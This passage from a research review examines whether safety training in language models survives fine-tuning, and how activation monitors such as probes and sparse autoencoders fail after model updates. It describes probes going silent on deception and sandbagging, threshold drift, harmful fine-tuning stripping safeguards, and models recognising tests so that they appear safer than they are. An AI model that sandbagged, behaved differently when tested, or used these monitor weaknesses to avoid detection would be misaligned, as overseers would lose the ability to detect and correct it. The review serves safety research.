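The researchers also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. The table shows misaligned choices on the first set of questions. The last column shows the results with an added instruction telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

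| When the model saw the documents | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| At the end only | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Training on the documents only at the end had the largest immediate effect, but post-training undid more of that effect. Misaligned choices rose by 14 points in the end-only model and by 4 points in the model trained on the documents throughout. This could mean that early learning lasts longer, but the second model was also trained on 11 times as many tokens of these documents.

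The midtraining and end-only models are a better comparison because they were trained on the same amount of this data. The end-only model held up better, but its documents were also more concentrated, making up half of the final billion tokens compared with about 1% of midtraining. Both late stages restarted the learning rate at three-quarters of its original peak, which may help explain why they worked. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with computer code, the models learned less from late data, which came when training updates had become small.

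Documents about badly behaved AI give stronger evidence against a simple rule that behavior learned early persists. When the model was trained on them throughout, misaligned choices rose to 51% before post-training but fell to 27% afterward, below the 35% for a model with no added documents. When it was trained on them only at the end, the rates were higher, at 74% and 46%, even though it had far less exposure to them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

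### How much could post-training have done?

The gap between 34% and 9% after post-training may exaggerate the advantage of pretraining. The pretraining documents were about deception and the pursuit of power, as was the test, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic material.

Two other models did well without special documents about AI. With the same instruction, Olmo 3 7B made misaligned choices 13.3% of the time and its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B, 7.7%. Both had different pretraining and more extensive post-training, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

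The documents' close resemblance to the test probably mattered too. When Tice and colleagues instead used fiction about kind and trustworthy AI characters, misaligned choices fell much less. More of the stories' text was plot and setting, and their situations were less like those in the test questions. On separate personality tests, post-training removed most of the differences that the pretraining data had produced.

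The questions also limit what the results can show. A model picking at random between two actions would be misaligned 50% of the time, and choosing the better of two written actions is much easier than acting well over a long task. Each kind of training data got only one training run. The published error bars cover eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, so they don't show how much the results of a second run would differ.

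### Further training on harmless and harmful data

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on about 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the rates of misaligned choices they had at the end of post-training, rather than drifting back toward their pretraining behavior as elasticity would predict.

This shows that the documents' effect can survive a good deal of harmless training, but not that it is sturdier than what models learn late. The model without the documents had improved from 45% to 35% in post-training, and this late improvement generally lasted too. The multiple-choice questions had also appeared in earlier training, which may have helped all the models keep answering the same way.

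A different kind of training did undo the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, the kind of narrow data that can cause emergent misalignment. Every model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently reduced the problem. This may be because the documents made a well-behaved AI character more familiar without weakening the harmful characters that such fine-tuning can strengthen.

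### Practicing safety judgments

In the experiments with warning tags, the tag could appear anywhere in a harmful passage, even before the harmful part. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead used safety reflection pretraining, which trains models to judge what they have just written. The researchers split pretraining text into segments of up to 100 words and added a short verdict after each, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. The text ended after any unsafe verdict, which taught the model to stop there.

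The researchers trained their main models, which had 1.7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. To separate the effects of the two stages, they put the verdicts in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows the share of unsafe replies in three tests of models whose weights had not changed since post-training.

| Where the model practiced verdicts | Harmful opening | Adversarial text, first set of requests | Adversarial text, second set |
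|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Practicing only in pretraining gave no protection. The model had seen verdicts throughout 100 billion tokens of text, but post-training without them removed the benefit. Early and extensive practice therefore doesn't guarantee that a behavior survives when later training rewards a different format. Early practice helped when post-training continued it, although most of the improvement came from post-training.

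Part of this help came from better recognition of harm. Models trained with verdicts in both stages identified 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for models trained with them only in post-training, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. Adding verdicts to pretraining made this training longer and also broader, because pretraining text covers many more subjects than post-training data. The advantage appeared at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but models with verdicts only in post-training improved quickly as size increased, so the gap in recognition could be smaller in much larger models.

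Practicing verdicts in both pretraining and post-training also made them harder to remove. Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on math. As fine-tuning on harmful answers continued, the model trained to give verdicts only in post-training quickly stopped giving them, while the other kept giving them for longer. This is nearly the right comparison between an early and a late behavior, except that the sturdier model again had far more practice.

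These results depend on the developer controlling the fine-tuning service. Li and colleagues mixed a few of the original training examples into the new data and prompted the model to begin each reply with a verdict. Without those two measures, unsafe replies rose from 0% to 20.75% after math training and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful training. People who download a model can skip both measures, so teaching safe behavior early protects models with published weights much less.

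Li and colleagues also tested the model that Maini and colleagues released. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the model gave unsafe replies more than 75% of the time, so its resistance to math training did not extend to deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards. It also often refused harmless requests, including one for help with a diaper advertisement.

### Harmful answers from harmless facts

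Removing harmful text may fail partly because models can infer harmful answers from harmless facts. Li and colleagues showed this using invented drugs and effects. Their filtered training text described what drugs do, including dangerous side effects, but contained no answers to requests for a drug that would cause a particular harm. A small model trained on this text still gave such answers 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, because it could reverse the facts it had learned.

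Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Keeping the facts and adding verdicts lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on legitimate questions. In this artificial world, teaching the model how to respond to dangerous information worked better than hiding all of it.

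### Changing the order of the same material

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives the best evidence that the order of training data can matter apart from its quantity. It trained models from 20 random starting points, using two schedules. One lowered the share of misaligned data from 80% to 5% during pretraining, and the other did the reverse.

At the end of pretraining, the models that had seen most of the bad data early behaved better than those that had seen most of it late, as expected, since their most recent data was cleaner. Fine-tuning then suppressed misaligned replies to ordinary prompts about equally well in both groups. But on prompts designed to bring out misalignment, the fine-tuned models with early bad data did worse than those with late bad data. The early group matched models that had seen a high level of bad data throughout, and the late group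 matched models that had seen a low level throughout.

This supports the idea that early learning is harder to remove, but it seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' result, in which documents about badly behaved AI did the most lasting damage when they came at the end. The designs differ in several ways. Tice and colleagues kept the share of bad documents at about 1% in the model that saw them throughout, so its exposure wasn't concentrated at the start. The other experiment used many passes through its data, which is unusual in pretraining a large language model. Neither result alone justifies a general rule about timing.

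Early exposure can also help models retain good performance through later training, even if the benefit isn't visible at first. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on web text, then on text about music, then on general instructions. Mixing some of the music data into the first stage made little difference to performance on music after the second stage, but after the third, the models with early exposure often performed significantly better. Testing right after post-training would not have revealed this benefit, just as it did not reveal the differences between Maini and colleagues' models. But the models with early exposure were also trained on music data in two separate stages, and that repetition may have helped.

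*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) proposes that the benefit comes partly from mixing specialized text with general text. No single training update then depends mainly on the specialized material, which makes the model less likely to merely memorize it. If this is right, developers might gain some of the same sturdiness late in training by mixing safety data with ordinary text.

Developers can test that with much less compute than repeating pretraining would take. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) adds a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, in which models train on equal parts ordinary midtraining text and documents about desired facts, rules or motivations. It uses larger models than the other experiments, including the 12- and 27-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 3, and varies the amount of training from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The documents helped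 when combined with post-training but were not a complete fix.

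## What does this mean for monitoring safety behaviors?

Many tools for inspecting a model can miss a feature that affects its behavior if the feature accounts for little of the variance in the model's activations. Linear probes are less likely to miss such features because researchers train them on labeled examples, but fine-tuning can make a probe unreliable even when the model still encodes the feature. Developers therefore need to check their monitors as well as the model's behavior each time they change the model.

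### Strong features can hide weak ones

A common first step in studying a network is to plot its activations along the two principal directions with the most variance. When Lampinen and colleagues did this for the network that reports an easy and a hard feature, the points formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect in the plot and appeared only in the third direction. As they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to later directions. The hard feature is also easy to miss when looking at individual units, because even the units that carried information about it usually responded more to the easy one.

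The same bias affects representational similarity analysis, a method for comparing two networks. For each network, researchers measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlate the two lists of distances. In the earlier two-feature layer, x = 3a·u + 1b·v, two inputs that differ only in a are 6 apart, two that differ only in b are 2 apart, and two that differ in both are about 6.3 apart.

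If further training removes b completely, inputs that differ in a are 6 apart and inputs that don't are 0 apart. Over the six pairs of the four possible inputs, the correlation between the old and new distances is 0.998. By this measure the network has hardly changed, although it has lost one of its two features.

Similarity scores were also misleading for trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues report that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features than like others trained on the same hard features. A high similarity score between a model's representations before and after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a safety behavior has survived.

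### How a sparse autoencoder loses a small feature

The basic kind of sparse autoencoder can drop small features because of the penalty that keeps its descriptions short. Suppose an activation contains a feature of size m along its own direction of length 1, and the autoencoder records it with strength c. If we ignore all other features, training minimizes

(m − c)² + λc

where c can't be negative and λ sets the size of the penalty. Raising c lowers the first term at a rate of 2(m − c) and raises the second at a rate of λ. The two balance when

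c = m − λ/2

If a feature's size m is λ/2 or less, the best recorded value is c = 0. With λ = 1, the autoencoder records a feature of size 3 as 2.5 and a feature of size 0.4 as 0. Recording the smaller feature in full would add 0.4 to the penalty and remove only 0.16 of error.

Researchers call this effect shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an autoencoder must both detect which features are present and estimate their strength. The penalty helps with detection but biases the strength estimates, so the paper's "gated" design separates the two tasks and limits the penalty's effect on estimation.

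*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured shrinkage by keeping an autoencoder's choice of features fixed and adjusting only their strengths to reduce the error. The strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average. They didn't rise in a TopK autoencoder, which has no such penalty and instead allows a fixed number of features per input. But that limit also creates a cutoff, because the autoencoder can leave out a small feature when enough larger ones are active.

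Whether an autoencoder learns a feature also depends on how often the feature occurs. In the example, recording a feature instead of ignoring it lowers the loss by (m − λ/2)² each time it occurs. With λ = 1, the reduction is 6.25 for a feature of size 3 and 0.25 for a feature of size 1. If the larger feature occurs in one token in 100,000 and the smaller one in one token in 100, recording the smaller one reduces the total loss 40 times as much, so an autoencoder with room for only one would do better to keep the smaller one. A refusal feature could therefore be missing from the dictionary even if the model encodes it strongly, because the autoencoder's training text contains few harmful requests.

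### Web text is poor material for finding refusal

This may explain a result in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). Kissane and colleagues trained two autoencoders on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using web text for one and conversations with chat models for the other. Each autoencoder had 32,768 dictionary entries and was trained on 400 million tokens.

On chat data, the web-text autoencoder explained 75% of the variance and the chat autoencoder explained 81%. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction, which took more than 32 entries from the web-text dictionary to reconstruct better than a single entry from the chat dictionary did. The web-text entry closest to refusal seemed to respond to any mention of harm, while the chat entry responded mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse.

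Both autoencoders were applied to the same model, so the poor result can't mean that the model encoded refusal weakly. The training text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on chat data and the base model's activations captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on web text and the chat model's own activations. Kissane and colleagues tested only one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of text and model and an older kind of sparsity penalty, so newer designs might do better on web text.

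*Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) uses autoencoders to separate features for harm from the refusal features that depend on them. A monitor could use that distinction to tell whether a model has stopped recognizing harmful requests or has only stopped refusing them.

Developers might also want to reuse a dictionary from before post-training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarizes two studies of this approach. In one, a dictionary from the base version of Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for the chat version's own dictionary, but the same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. In the other, base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and their features activated in different patterns. These results are averages over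 all features, and Kissane and colleagues' experiment shows that a dictionary can perform well on average but still describe refusal poorly.

### Do probes still work after fine-tuning?

Monitoring a model with probes takes little extra computation, since probes reuse what the model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected attempts to bypass safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, with almost no added computation. Google uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

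But developers may keep using a probe after updating the model it was trained on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changed the models in up to 12 ways and retested the same probes. Duan measured AUC, which for a harmfulness probe is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

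Quantization lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases, compared with 43% for LoRA fine-tuning and 54% for fine-tuning a quantized model. The table gives results for each kind of probe over all the changes, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Drops of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
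| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Requests that a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

The last probe was the most stable, which we would not expect if features tied to late training were always the most fragile. But its labels mark whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model refused it, and base models already encode much of that information. Duan suggests that specific details such as personal information may lie in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to handle personal information differently, which probably added to the effect.

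In most cases the feature had moved rather than disappeared. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although success only required recovering half the lost AUC or raising AUC above 0.70.

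Tsatsos found that probes for harmful requests were much more stable. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of prompts.

A probe can still work after a fairly large rotation because it captures the part of the feature that lies along the old direction. If the feature rotates by an angle θ, that part is cos θ of its original size, or 82% at 35°. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, slightly more than this calculation predicts. In those models, 38 directions for properties unrelated to safety rotated about as much as the safety direction, so the safety direction wasn't unusually unstable.

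The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, and Duan's most stable probe used the same set. Tsatsos also chose a suitable layer for each model, while Duan tested six fixed layers. But a stable probe can still be inaccurate. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

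Probes can also be designed to depend less on exact directions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations for several hundred fixed examples. If an update rotated all activations together, these angles would stay the same. Probes that used the angles degraded less after updates than standard probes. They also worked on other models, though they sometimes failed on a model that still clearly encoded the property they were meant to detect.

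### The right ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC measures how well a probe ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, but a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones.

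If an update raises every score by 1.3, AUC doesn't change, because the gap between the groups is the same. But the old threshold now flags about 15% of harmless requests. If the update lowers every score by 1.3, the monitor raises almost no false alarms but catches only 64% of harmful requests. Users would probably notice the extra false alarms in the first case, but the second could look like an improvement because false alarms fall.

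Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found such shifts in public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed through an update. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in these 11 comparisons, even though the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine comparisons, which differed from the rest in the kind of update and the prompt format, so it is unclear how common the problem is in practice.

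Shire and Kim corrected the false alarm rate by resetting the monitor's threshold. They ran stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them, which brought the average rate to within 4% of its target in the first set of comparisons. This method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble the ones the monitor will be used on. Measuring how many harmful requests the monitor will catch still requires a test on labeled harmful prompts.

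Duan's repair can leave the threshold wrong even when it restores the ranking. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of the repair left the false-alarm rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

### Narrow training leaves visible traces

Some late training is easy to detect without knowing what to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned to learn something specific, such as a false fact, a habit of giving bad advice or a secret word in a guessing game. Like Slocum and colleagues, they averaged the differences that fine-tuning made to activations on ordinary web text. They used 10,000 texts and took a separate average for each of the first five tokens at a middle layer.

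Averaging can reveal a shift too small to see in any one text. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, the average of 10,000 independent differences has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a constant shift of 0.05 would stand out clearly. Neither principal components nor variance explained would reveal it.

Minder and colleagues interpreted the average difference by finding the words it made most likely and by using it to steer the model's writing. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "culinary," and steering made the model answer a request for a joke with something like a recipe.

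They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The first agent also got most of the details right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the second.

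The traces remained visible even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat models with base models, though that difference also included everything changed by chat training. In these models, the last and narrowest stage of training left the clearest traces.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always favoring baking-related text, and nothing in the data penalizes it for doing so on other topics. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the average difference with the original model's values. This made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them also got better at predicting ordinary web text, and the result for the third was unclear.

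When the training data also includes ordinary text, a constant shift toward baking no longer helps, because it worsens predictions on other subjects. The model does better by learning to apply the new material only where it is relevant. Adding one web text for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. In the smallest Llama model, the added text also reduced belief in the false fact, so its traces were weaker partly because the training was less successful.

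Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, probably because it covers so many subjects. The method is therefore more useful for detecting a narrow addition to a model than for checking whether broad safety training is intact.

### A quiet probe is weak evidence of absence

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a probe may not recognize an unfamiliar version of the behavior. *Cross-dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tested probes on models with 1 to 9 billion weights. The probes had an average AUC of about 0.9 on new examples from their training dataset, but only 0.468 on other deception datasets. Probes trained on deceptive role-play did even worse on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Their AUC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. These models are small, and larger ones may encode deception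 more consistently.

Training on another subject may cause similar failures. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) reports that researchers at FAR.AI found that ordinary reinforcement learning on coding lowered the AUC of deception probes on other tasks from 0.991 to 0.376.

When a probe flags nothing, how much that should reassure us depends on how often it misses the behavior. The probe described earlier catches 95% of harmful requests. If 10% of the requests it checks are harmful, a request it doesn't flag has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful. After the downward shift in scores, that chance rises to 3.8%, more than seven times as high, even though the monitor seems to be working more smoothly than before.

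### What to check after an update

Developers need to test both the probe and the model's behavior, because a probe can fail while the model stays safe, or keep detecting harm after the model becomes unsafe. They should measure the probe's detection and false-alarm rates on the updated model and reset or retrain the probe if necessary. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does part of this by fitting a truth probe to the original model and reporting how the probe's performance drifts on each fine-tuned version.

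Developers should test behavior after each stage of training, because a later stage can undo the gains of an earlier one. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that supervised fine-tuning strengthened safety-related values in OLMo 3 7B and that preference training then weakened them. Testing only at the end would have missed this reversal. Before training on the preference data, they could also use it to predict much of the change, which might let developers find a problem before it occurs.

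Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoint can help find what caused a change in its behavior. In *Probe-based data attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, OLMo 2 7B learned during preference training to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire used a probe to find the training examples responsible. Removing them and repeating the training reduced the harmful behavior by 63% without lowering general performance.

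Behavioral tests can also mislead, because some models recognize when they are being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often models mention this in their reasoning. Earlier work found that doing so can make models look safer than they are. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose in supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply in preference training and rose again in reinforcement learning. If a later checkpoint scores as safer, part of the gain could therefore come from the model recognizing more of the tests, so developers should compare how often each checkpoint mentions being tested as well as the safety scores.
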